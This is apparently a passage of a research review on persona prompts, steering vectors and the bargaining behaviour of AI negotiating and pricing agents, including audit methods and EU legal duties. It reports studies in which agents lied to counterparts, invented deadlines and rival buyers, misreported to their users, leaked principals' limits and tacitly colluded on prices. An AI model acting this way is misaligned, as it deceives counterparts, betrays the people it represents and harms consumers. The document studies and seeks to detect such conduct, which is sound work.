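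This doesn't mean that personas in general are weak. Kayla's biography doesn't mention how much she would share, whereas the text used to derive the vectors states the motive. "You are a rationally optimizing agent" is a short persona, so a fairer comparison would have tested that sentence as a prompt against the vector derived from it. The 1% to 6% also measures only differences between biographies, so the analysis would miss the effect if having any biography raised every offer by the same amount.

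Presenting the dictator game as a sale also changes the social situation. A buyer who gets no discount has paid the market price and hasn't been left out the way a recipient who gets nothing in the original game has. A model with a preference for fairness could therefore still offer no discount.

Steering was less dependable in a job-search task, where the model had to accept a wage or wait for a better one. A vector for risk tolerance changed Phi 4's apparent patience over a wide range but had no effect on Gemma 3. Personas explained at most about 6% of the variation in any model.

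### Naming a trait or stating its rule

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison much like that of Ferraz and colleagues, between weak prompts, which only name a trait, and strong ones, which state how someone with the trait decides. Llama 3 8B chose between two ways to divide money with a partner in 240 situations, with five runs of each. The weak prompt for self-interest was "Imagine that you are a self-interested person". The strong one was "Imagine that you prioritize maximizing your own payoff".

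The table shows how strongly each motive predicted the model's choices, with higher numbers meaning a closer match. The simple vector uses the same general method as Sun and Zhang's. The paper's new adaptive method builds several vectors for a trait and picks one to suit each input.

| Motive | No persona | Trait named | Rule stated | Simple vector | Adaptive vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the partner | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
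| Equality | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Own payoff | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Total payoff | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

For all four motives, stating the rule worked better than naming the trait. The paper treats the strong prompt as an artificial upper limit because it reveals the scoring criterion. Revealing the criterion is a problem when testing whether the model understands a trait, but a deployer who only wants a certain behaviour has no reason to avoid it.

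The paper reports that adaptive steering improved scores by 292% on average, compared with 272% for the weak prompt, which names the trait. Those percentages are large mainly because two of the starting scores were below 0.1. In absolute terms, the average increase was 0.30 for adaptive steering, 0.28 for naming the trait and 0.49 for stating the rule. The paper had no separate set of situations for checking its steering settings, which may have inflated the results for the steering vectors.

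Strong prompts worked better than vectors except for self-interest. Naming self-interest in the prompt had no effect, and stating it as a rule scored 0.68, compared with 0.88 for the simple vector. Sun and Zhang had tried to produce selfishness by reversing a vector for altruism. A vector built for self-interest may work much better, although the two studies used different models and choices.

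## Whether models have stable bargaining dispositions

Steering can make a model more generous in an experiment, but a deployer also needs to know how the model will bargain without steering, next week, with a slightly different prompt. That depends on whether the model has a **disposition**, a tendency to act in a certain way across different prompt wordings, situations and times.

A stable disposition doesn't require the same choice every time. Claude Opus 4.6 usually cooperates after its opponent has cooperated and seldom does after a defection, and a person who played that way would seem quite consistent. But if a model has a stable disposition, four things should be true:

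- Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning should leave its choices about the same.
- If it is more generous than other models in one game, it should be more generous in related games.
- Personas should move it from a recognisable starting point, so that a generous model told to be selfish still gives more than a selfish model told the same thing.
- Its behaviour should be similar from one session to the next.

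### Splitting up the variation

Researchers can test these predictions by working out how much of the variance in their results comes from each source:

total = model + persona + wording + interactions + chance

An **interaction** means that the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a persona changes one model more than another.

Here is an invented example, in which two models divide 100 units. The table shows how much each gives away on average.

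| | Kind persona, wording 1 | Kind persona, wording 2 | Tough persona, wording 1 | Tough persona, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 60 | 56 | 40 | 36 |
| **Model B** | 36 | 32 | 32 | 28 |

Model A averages 48 and Model B 32, so each is 8 units from the overall average of 40, and the models contribute a variance of 8² = 64. By the same method, the personas contribute 36 and the wordings 4. The personas are 20 units apart in Model A but only 4 apart in Model B, and this interaction adds 16. If chance adds 80, the total variance is 200, of which the model accounts for 32%, the persona 18%, the interaction 8%, the wording 2% and chance 40%.

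Model A gives more than Model B in every column, as we would expect if the difference between them were stable. But the percentages depend on what the researcher chose to vary. If the two wordings were five times as far apart, the share attributed to the model would fall from 32% to 22%, even though the difference between the models would be the same.

Published results vary widely, partly for this reason. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variance in models' ratings of themselves, while the choice of model explained 0.3% and the prompt 0.5%. But personas can explain far less of what models do. In Cook and colleagues' dictator games, differences between biographies hardly affected most models' choices.

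Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, gave ten personas to GPT-4o and two open models and had them play three investigation games. The games had the same rules and moves and differed only in their story, which was a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a jewel theft. The study measured how often agents read documents, talked to characters or ran tests. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in these actions as the persona did.

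Personas still mattered a great deal within a single story. But a classifier trained to recognise the personas from behaviour in one story identified them only 10.4% of the time in another, compared with 10% for guessing. The personas that carried over best contained words that matched an available move, such as a preference for conversation in a game with a "talk" option. Removing those words from one such persona cut its consistency across stories by 95%.

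None of these games involved bargaining, but a deployer who tests a "fair-minded" persona in a dictator game and then has the agent negotiate the price of a car may have the same problem.

How well a model plays relative to other models also depends on the game. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had 12 models play 50 games, and the variance from this interaction between model and game was about a third as large as the variance between the models' average results. Leaving out one model, Llama 3.3 70B, raised the ratio to about two thirds. The study measured how well models played, not how generous they were. If generosity followed a similar pattern, a model's average generosity would be a useful but imperfect guide to its generosity in any particular game.

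### Differences between developers and generations

The best evidence for stable dispositions comes from Affonso's comparison of 25 models. The four large Claude models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, and the smaller Haiku models 39% to 40%. The developer was a better predictor of a model's cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Affonso randomised the labels and order of the moves, so a preference for a particular letter can't explain these differences.

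Dispositions do not carry over reliably to a developer's next model. OpenAI's Mini models cooperated 50.3% of the time in the GPT-4o generation, 38.5% in GPT-4.1 and 6.3% in GPT-5. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, rising from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3. A company that upgraded its agent from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini could get a much less cooperative agent without changing the persona prompt.

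How often a model cooperates is also a poor predictor of how hard it bargains. When models stated how much of a shared sum they wanted, their demands ranged from 32% to 51%, regardless of how often they cooperated in other games.

Affonso tested each frontier model only once per combination of game and opponent. Affonso also planned to vary the cover story, the goal and the personality prompt, but did not do so at scale. The results are therefore much better evidence of consistency across games than across wordings.

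*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) did vary the prompt. The study used the **centipede game**, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass, and a pot grows by 40 units each turn. Whoever stops the game takes 75% of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. Stopping on the first turn gives the player who stops 30 units and the other player 10, while stopping on the third gives them 90 and 30. Both players do better if the game goes on for a while, but each wants to stop just before the other does.

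The choice of model affected behaviour more than the prompt did, even though one prompt described the model as a participant and the other as an expert predicting what participants would do. Behaviour again changed sharply between versions. GPT-5.1 always passed when the game ended in an even split, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, stopped at every turn from the third onwards.

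Some of the consistency may come from models misunderstanding the game. Three of the eight models scored below 23% on a comprehension test, including two of the three that stopped at nearly every turn. The researchers also measured the models' social preferences by having them choose between ways to share money. Their choices changed with the type of prompt and the order of the options, so the models' moves in the game were more stable than the preferences that might have explained them.

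Newer models may be more consistent. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform them. They found stable preferences, such as an aversion to tedious work, which were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. This fits Perrault and Wilder's expectation that later models will have more persistent dispositions, although choosing a task involves no counterpart and no money.

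### Even splits and small changes of wording

Many models divide money evenly by default. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game's instructions and ran each ten times with eight models. They also varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit. Most models typically gave away half, well above the human average.

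Claude 3 Haiku rarely departed from an even split. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 Mini were erratic, and Gemini gave away far more when the currency was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" usually had little effect, but DeepSeek's long chatbot prompt made several models more generous. The paper contradicts itself about DeepSeek and Llama, describing them as stable but also as more generous with that prompt.

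A model may also choose an even split more because it is a safe answer than out of generosity. In Li and Shirado's experiments, DeepSeek-V3 gave away 49% in the dictator game but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas and 23 of 100 public goods games. Li and Shirado cite research showing that people, by contrast, behave fairly consistently across such games.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found that five of ten models offered less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. This is inconsistent, because the risk of rejection should make ultimatum offers at least as high. Adding one sentence that told the models to act like humans raised offers in seven models, many of which already offered more than people do. The researchers conclude that the models were reacting to the wording rather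 than drawing on knowledge of how people behave.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve of their models avoided risk when choosing investments, but that the preferences they measured changed with the prompt. Adding a third option also changed how the models ranked the first two, which violates a basic rule of consistent choice.

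### Do personas work the same way in every model?

Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, had ten models play 10,000 dictator games each and later added an eleventh, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. Each game used a random persona that combined nine demographic characteristics with a Myers-Briggs personality type. Ma concludes that the personas' effects follow no clear pattern, either between model families or within them. A higher income made four of the Llama and Gemma models more generous but made Qwen2.5-72B less generous. Introverts gave more than extraverts in Llama 3.1 70B and less in the 405B version. None of the persona's characteristics had a significant effect in GPT-4o.

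Ma's table shows more agreement than this conclusion suggests. For education, gender and three of the four personality scales, every statistically significant effect was in the same direction as in human studies. For income, marriage and introversion, the direction differed between models. Many of the other apparent disagreements are between a significant effect and one that was not significant. Some models also had little usable data because Ma kept only games with correct arithmetic, which left 9,633 games for Llama 70B but 535 for Qwen2.5-7B.

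In the invented example, the kind persona increased giving in both models but by very different amounts, and Ma's results mostly follow the same pattern. The direction of a persona's effect is again more consistent across models than its size.

The models responded more similarly to changes in the situation than to changes in most of the persona's traits. Nine of the eleven models gave more to a stranger they would meet afterwards than to one they would never meet.

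### Reasoning and cooperation

Step-by-step reasoning can change a model's choices more than most personas do. Li and Shirado compared models from four families with and without it. The table shows how often the models cooperated in single-round games.

| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma, no reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, no reasoning | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
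| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its extended thinking mode | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

GPT-4o and o1 also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap between them. A more informative test compared GPT-4o's answers with and without reasoning steps. In the public goods game, it cooperated 96% of the time when it answered at once and 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. But GPT-4o had written the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The steps may therefore have encouraged self-interest as well as adding reasoning.

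*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game and could join a group whose members rewarded or punished one another. GPT-4o contributed an average of 13.7 of its 20 tokens, while o1-mini contributed 5.4. But o3-mini's contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting to 12.6 at its highest, so more reasoning does not always reduce cooperation.

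These models are all out of date, but their results suggest testing any default behavior both with and without reasoning. GPT-4o's cooperation looked nearly perfect until the model had to reason about it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed. A deployer who tests an agent with reasoning turned off to save money could be misled about how it will behave with reasoning turned on.

### When the user is present

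An agent's user may answer questions, change the instructions or approve the final deal, but most tests leave this person out. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared negotiations with and without a user in 11,200 runs, using seven games and eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

When there was no simulated user, the agent's prompt described what the user wanted. In the other runs, GPT-5.6 Terra played the user, and the agent had to ask it for this information in a private conversation. The agent could also consult the user during the negotiation and needed the user's consent to a deal. Some users took part throughout, some only at the start, and passive ones answered every message with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you".

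| User | Change in payout | Misconduct toward counterpart | Misconduct toward user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.6% | – |
| Passive | −0.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Involved at the start | +7.0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| Involved throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

Agents with an involved user bargained harder. They conceded in smaller steps and made an average of 5.0 offers instead of 2.9. They presented one of the user's flexible wishes as a fixed demand in 17% of runs, compared with 3% without a user. One user had called a price "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the counterpart that the price was non-negotiable.

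Misconduct toward counterparts roughly doubled. Most of the increase came from false statements about the negotiation. For example, one agent said the counterpart had raised its offer by $1,000 when the offer had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. Some of these statements may come from confusion, and Pan and colleagues call the category "misunderstanding". Other agents invented deadlines or rival buyers.

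With a passive user, payouts did not change, but misconduct toward counterparts still rose by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.9 points with a fully involved user. When the researchers controlled for conversation length, the increase with an involved user fell to 2.0 points, so longer conversations explain only part of the effect.

The effect also depended on the model. In Claude Haiku 4.5, misconduct toward counterparts rose from 3.4% without a user to 12.9% with one. In GPT-5.6 Terra, it was 1.4% without a user and 0.4% with one.

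A static test, which gives the agent a fixed description of its user and nobody to talk to, would miss most of this misconduct. There is no user to receive false reports, and the situation that leads to some of the false statements to counterparts never arises. Examining the deals more closely would not help, because misconduct had almost no correlation with payout. A deployer could test ten wordings of a persona, get the same prices each time and conclude that the agent was consistent, but its conduct could still change once real customers started using it.

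### Three accounts of the evidence

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot's behaviour as role play, which lets us use familiar psychological terms without attributing human characteristics to the model. On this view, when a model playing a ruthless trader makes a low offer, the offer reflects the character, and it makes little sense to ask whether the model itself is ruthless. If that is right, behaviour should change with the character, and capable models should play the same character in similar ways.

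A model's behaviour does often change with the character it plays, but different models play the same character quite differently, as the four models in Split or Steal did. Models also differ without a persona, as the Qwen models did from Llama and Mistral in the climate policy game. A defender of this view could reply that a model without a persona is still playing a character, the helpful assistant, and that some of the assistant's behaviour carries over into its other roles.

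Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls the Assistant a "privileged persona" because later training favours it without removing the other characters.

A persona prompt would then modify a default character that the developer has trained. If so, defaults should persist across games, differ between developers and change when the training changes, and Affonso found all three. Sun and Zhang's altruism direction is also compatible with this account, but a model that only played roles would need to represent altruism too.

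The erratic results are harder to explain, because a stable character has no reason to give more when "Bitcoin" is written as "BTC". In the forum post *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. Their account is also hard to disprove, because it does not specify how much a default can vary before it stops being a character.

A more sceptical view is that most measured traits are artefacts of the prompt's wording. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had models play a simplified race to develop AI, argues this for attitudes to risk. It treats a risk persona as "a strong policy prompt", not as evidence of a stable risk preference in the model. If this is true of traits in general, changing the wording should affect the results about as much as changing the model does.

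When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, switching the prompt from prose to bullets changed their cooperation by slightly more than the 70-point gap between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models. But the format changes that Ye and colleagues tested had little effect on DeepSeek-V3.2. Wording therefore seems to explain much of what researchers measure in some models and little in others.

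That the large Claude models behave similarly also counts against the sceptical view, since artefacts of wording would not obviously produce nearly the same cooperation rate in four models. A sceptic could answer that Affonso used only one prompt format, and that models with similar training may respond to it in the same way. Running the same games with ten different wordings would help settle this. If the models stayed in roughly the same order, the differences between them would be hard to dismiss as artefacts.

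### Do people have stable dispositions?

People also act differently in different roles. A buyer for a supermarket chain may haggle over every cent at work and tip generously at dinner, and nobody would conclude that she has no character. In the human studies that Ma reviews, people give more to friends than to strangers in dictator games. Pan and colleagues cite research in which people negotiating for others changed their strategy, and sometimes their ethics, depending on how involved those others were.

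A model may have a stable bargaining disposition even if its behaviour changes with a new persona or an attentive user, because either can give a negotiator a reason to act differently. A change in behaviour is much stronger evidence of instability when it results from something that gives no such reason, such as the use of a bulleted list.

Human choices can also depend on wording, so the fairest standard for models is how much people's behaviour changes in the same test. Einwiller and colleagues compared their models with human averages from earlier studies but did not give people the ten versions of the instructions.

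## What deployers can change unseen and how it could be detected

If switching a prompt from prose to a bulleted list can change how often GPT-5.2 cooperates, anyone who edits a prompt can change other people's deals, intentionally or not. The people affected rarely see the edit, and most make too few deals to notice its effect.

### Who sees what

Suppose a retailer gives shoppers an assistant that haggles with outside sellers. The retailer is the deployer, the shopper is the principal and the seller is the counterpart.

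| | Deployer | Principal | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System prompt** | Writes it | Usually can't see it | Can't see it |
| **Principal's limit** | Can see it | Sets it | Learns it only if the agent reveals it |
| **Messages during the negotiation** | Can see them if it keeps logs | Can often see them | Sees them |
| **The final deal** | Sees it | Sees it | Sees it |
| **Other customers' deals** | Sees them | Can't see them | Can't see them |

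The last row is the biggest obstacle to detection. Usually only the deployer has enough deals to measure a persona effect.

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, treat this as a new version of an old economic problem: someone who delegates a task can't fully observe whoever carries it out. With AI agents, users may not even know whom the agent works for. A shopping assistant, for example, could also serve the retailer, the model's developer or an advertiser. Stocker and Lehr call these hidden parties "shadow principals" and warn that users may believe they alone control an agent that someone else is also steering. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how often this happens.

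Agents can also have too little information about the people they represent. In Project Swap, where Anthropic employees' agents traded books, each agent ranked ten books after a five-minute chat with its owner. The agents' rankings matched their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners. Someone whose agent gets a poor deal therefore can't assume that a hidden persona caused it.

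### A character or a price rule

A deployer that wants higher prices can write "Do not sell below $18,000". Anyone who reads this rule can see its purpose, and a single sale at $17,500 would show that the agent broke it.

The deployer could instead write "You are a proud craftsman who knows what his work is worth". A reviewer could approve that sentence without realising that it affects prices, because it contains no number and reads like advice about tone. Its effect depends on the model, the language and the counterpart, much as the headstrong persona raised Gemini's agreement rate in English and lowered it in Korean.

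A sentence that gives the model a character can change prices by design or by accident. One deployer might test forty characters and keep the craftsman because he earned the most, while another might choose him because he suits the brand and never look at the prices. Customers would get the same terms from both. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the deployer's records, which might show whether it compared prices before choosing the character and whether it kept the character after learning his effect on them.

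A brand character can also cost the deployer money. For example, a hotel chain's booking agent that is prompted to be warm and eager to please may give away discounts.

### Real goods and a hidden difference

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee's answers shaped their agent's system prompt, and each had a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, and nobody could intervene.

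The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants learned about this difference only at the end. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

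Opus, the stronger model, did better than Haiku. In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same one for $65.

The participants' instructions mattered less. One participant asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. Sellers who asked for an aggressive agent sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the $6 difference was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers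 paid.

These results don't rule out an effect from aggressive instructions. The estimated effect on the chance of a sale was +5.2 percentage points (p = 0.43), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −8 to +18 points. For aggressive buyers, the equivalent interval runs from paying about $3 less to about $4.50 more. A saving of $3 would be larger than the benefit of having Opus as a buyer.

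The comparison between models and instructions is also uneven. In the mixed markets, Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions. Those who wanted tough agents may have differed in other ways, such as owning better things, which would also explain their higher asking prices. Imas, Lee and Misra found that prompts made a large difference in their car negotiations, and Anthropic acknowledges that its result is somewhat in tension with theirs.

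Participants had trouble noticing which model had represented them. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could be due to chance, but 28 people are too few to show that nobody can tell the difference. The true share who would prefer Opus could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%.

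Project Deal therefore gives some reason to doubt that a tough tone earns much between capable agents in a friendly market. The MIT competition, in which warm prompts closed more deals, suggests that tone matters more when negotiations often fail. But if a persona cost each customer $2.50, they probably wouldn't notice. The employees struggled to notice a loss of that size even though they could compare results from all four markets, whereas an ordinary customer sees only one.

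One employee requested the most conspicuous persona in the market, an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent stayed in character throughout, so agents probably didn't ignore aggressive instructions, even though those instructions had only a weak effect. People can easily notice a style like that without knowing whether it changed the price.

### Prompt wording and the price of a product

Small differences in wording had a clearer effect on agents that set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The agents could not exchange messages.

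Every prompt made long-run profit the top priority. The first version then told the agent to explore different strategies without taking actions that "undermine profitability". The second told it to include "risky or aggressive options" and pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Neither version mentioned cooperating with the competitor. Both resemble a persona prompt in that they look harmless and never state a price, though neither assigns a persona.

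Both versions led to prices above the competitive price of 1.47, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. With the second version, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price and the 1.92 a monopolist would charge. The first version led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The gap between the two versions was large enough to establish with 21 runs of each.

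The agents' plans help explain the gap, because agents with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then raised its price by an average of about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount.

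Even experts can struggle to predict an edit's effect. The researchers changed the second version to say that earlier profit was preferable to later profit, which in theory should make agents more willing to cut prices. The average price did not change, but the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the new sentence shifted the model's reasoning toward the future.

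The first version was also less profitable when only one firm used it. That firm's agent still set a higher price than a competitor using the second version, and the competitor earned more. A seller therefore benefits from the first version mainly if its competitors use something similar, which is more likely when many sellers adopt the same ready-made prompt.

In February 2026, the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the first wording. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive level. The high prices persisted in a newer model, but nobody has shown that the gap between the two wordings also persists. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports collusion in experiments with groups of Claude agents.

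A merchant who wanted to avoid all this might ask the model whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT this question, the answer was no.

### How a paired audit works

A **paired audit** is a more reliable check. A tester fixes the model version, its settings, the items for sale, both sides' limits and the counterpart. The tester then runs the negotiation many times with the persona and many times with neutral text of similar length, in random order, and compares agreement rates as well as prices. The tester should also repeat the audit with other wordings of the same persona.

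The reverse comparison keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of pricing agents, gave models from four providers identical prompts at the same temperature, so differences in wording could not explain differences between the models.

The tester also has to decide how many runs are enough. For agreement rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each condition is approximately:

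n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% **power**, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. Suppose the persona lowers the agreement rate from 55% to 45%:

n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2475) / 0.01 ≈ 388

Detecting a 10-point change around a 50% agreement rate therefore takes about 390 runs per condition, or 780 in total. A 20-point change takes about 95 runs per condition, and a 5-point change takes about 1,560 per condition.

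Many persona experiments are too small to detect small changes in agreement rates. Keluskar and colleagues ran 100 negotiations per condition, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points when agreement rates are near 50%. Eom and Khandwekar ran 72 for each combination of persona and language, which raises the threshold to about 23 points. The largest effects in both studies are well above these thresholds, but the studies would probably have missed a persona that changed one deal in ten.

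Matching the runs can reduce the number of negotiations needed. If the tester plays each situation once with the persona and once without it, and only 30% of these pairs end differently, about 230 pairs are enough to detect a 10-point change. The situations need to vary, because 390 negotiations over one bicycle would show only how the persona affects the sale of that bicycle. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) uses a similar design to test agents that negotiate for people. The agent plays each of 252 situations against seven tactics, so every comparison is between versions of the same situation.

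### What outsiders can establish

A regulator or journalist who can't see the prompt can still test an agent by posing as a customer. They can send the same requests under men's and women's names to check whether it treats them differently, and repeat the test each month to check whether its terms have changed.

Outsiders usually can't establish that a persona is responsible for a change in an agent's behavior. If an agent started closing fewer deals in April, its deployer might have changed the persona, the model or the minimum price. Outsiders can't remove the persona to see what happens, and if every customer gets the same one, there is no unaffected group for comparison.

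An individual counterpart has almost no chance of detecting the persona from one negotiation. In the example above, a negotiation fails 55% of the time with the persona and 45% of the time without it, so a failure is only 1.22 times as likely with the persona, which makes it very weak evidence. A deployer with 10,000 negotiations for each version of its prompt could detect a change of just 2 percentage points in the failure rate.

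Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that people will see only the outcome of most exchanges between agents. He asks whether someone harmed by an outcome will be able to reach anyone with the authority to correct it. If a persona prompt contributed to the harm, that person would first have to show that something had gone wrong, and the deployer has most of the evidence.

### Firms have always coached salespeople

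A deployer could reply that firms have always told their sales staff how to behave, and that no customer expects to read the training manual. On this view, a tough persona is ordinary coaching, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere.

This is a good defence of a seller's own agent, at least when customers know whom the agent represents and can buy from other sellers. Car buyers, for example, already assume that the dealer's staff want a high price.

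That defence is weak when the agent is supposed to work for the person it disadvantages. If a retailer made a shopper's own assistant give in easily, that would be closer to bribing the shopper's lawyer than to managing a sales team.

A deployer can also try hundreds of versions of a prompt before choosing one, and an edit can reach every negotiation at once. Coaching has less reach because salespeople interpret their instructions differently, forget them and sometimes object to them.

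But agents are also easier to audit than human salespeople, because a deployer can run the same negotiation 390 times with a different persona each time. It is therefore reasonable to expect a large deployer to know how its agent's persona affects prices, even if nobody expected a sales manager to know this about a salesperson's personality.

### Prompt disclosure

The most direct remedy would be to require deployers to publish their system prompts. This would expose crude instructions, such as an order to invent rival buyers, but it would be less effective at exposing subtle ones. The first version of Fish and colleagues' prompt looks like sensible business advice, and its effect became clear only when they ran it.

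Publishing prompts could also harm the people an agent represents, because a prompt may contain their limits. Liu tested this harm with a simple rule-based agent that normally captured 70% of the gain available to its principal. When Liu added one sentence revealing the principal's limit, the agent captured none. This is a worst case, because Liu programmed the counterpart to offer exactly the limit once it was revealed, and real counterparts often fail to exploit such information.

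Publishing a pricing prompt may also create legal risk. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's advice to keep pricing algorithms confidential, because regulators or plaintiffs could interpret disclosure as communication with competitors. A deployer would avoid both problems by giving the prompt confidentially to an auditor, with test values in place of real limits. The auditor could then run the prompt as well as read it.

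### Loyalty duties

Another option is to require agents to act in their principal's interest. Liu turned five duties from American agency law into automatic checks on negotiation records, and the main score uses three of them. An agent breaches the duty of loyalty if it accepts terms worse than the principal's limit, the duty of authority if it takes a step without asking for the required approval, and the duty of confidentiality if it reveals the limit or other sensitive facts.

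Across 17 open models, 48% of the agreements breached at least one of these duties, with rates ranging from 18% to 96% depending on the model. One agent negotiating a credit on a client's internet bill told the provider that it needed "at or above $145", and the client got exactly $145. A measure that counted only completed deals would have recorded this as a success.

All the models were open, with up to 120 billion parameters, and ran with reasoning off or set to low, so frontier agents may do better. Liu tested some remedies on one of them, Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of duties in the prompt did not significantly change its overall success. Software that blocked unauthorised steps prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not stop leaks, because it did not inspect the messages.

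These checks would also miss a persona that made the agent timid. Suppose the client's minimum is $145 and a firmer agent could have got $200. An agent that reveals nothing, gets any approval it needs and accepts $146 would pass all three checks. To detect the loss, someone would have to compare the result with what the same agent achieves without the persona.

A duty of loyalty protects only the principal, so a seller's agent that pushes a buyer into a bad deal may still be loyal. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that before sending its own agents into such negotiations, Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

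### Logs and outcomes

Both remedies work better with good records. A useful log would include the exact prompt and model version as well as the messages and the deal. An investigator could use it to rerun a disputed negotiation with a different persona, much as Fish and colleagues rewound their simulation to replace an agent's plan. The conversation and price alone would not be enough to do this.

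Stocker and Lehr argue that transparency solves only part of the problem and that effective governance also requires ways to measure the outcomes of agents' bargaining. A deployer could compare average terms before and after every change to the prompt, and between groups of customers. These comparisons would reveal accidental effects, which a rule against deliberate manipulation would not cover. A sudden change in the averages would be a reason to run a paired audit, since the averages alone would not show the cause.

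### Duties in force

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a persona that tells an agent to deceive vulnerable customers about a large purchase, but probably not one that makes it concede slowly. A loss of a few euros is also unlikely to count as significant harm.

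Since August 2026, Article 50 of the same law has required providers to ensure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The notice doesn't have to describe the AI's persona. Disclosure could cost the principal money, since players labelled as AI earned 18% less in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining experiment.

EU consumer law covers some of what an agent might say in character. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false claims that an offer is available only for a very limited time, so a business risks breaking the law if its agent invents a deadline to hurry a consumer. Online sellers must also tell consumers when an automated system has personalised a price. But it isn't clear that this rule applies when every customer deals with the same persona, even if that persona raises the price for all of them.

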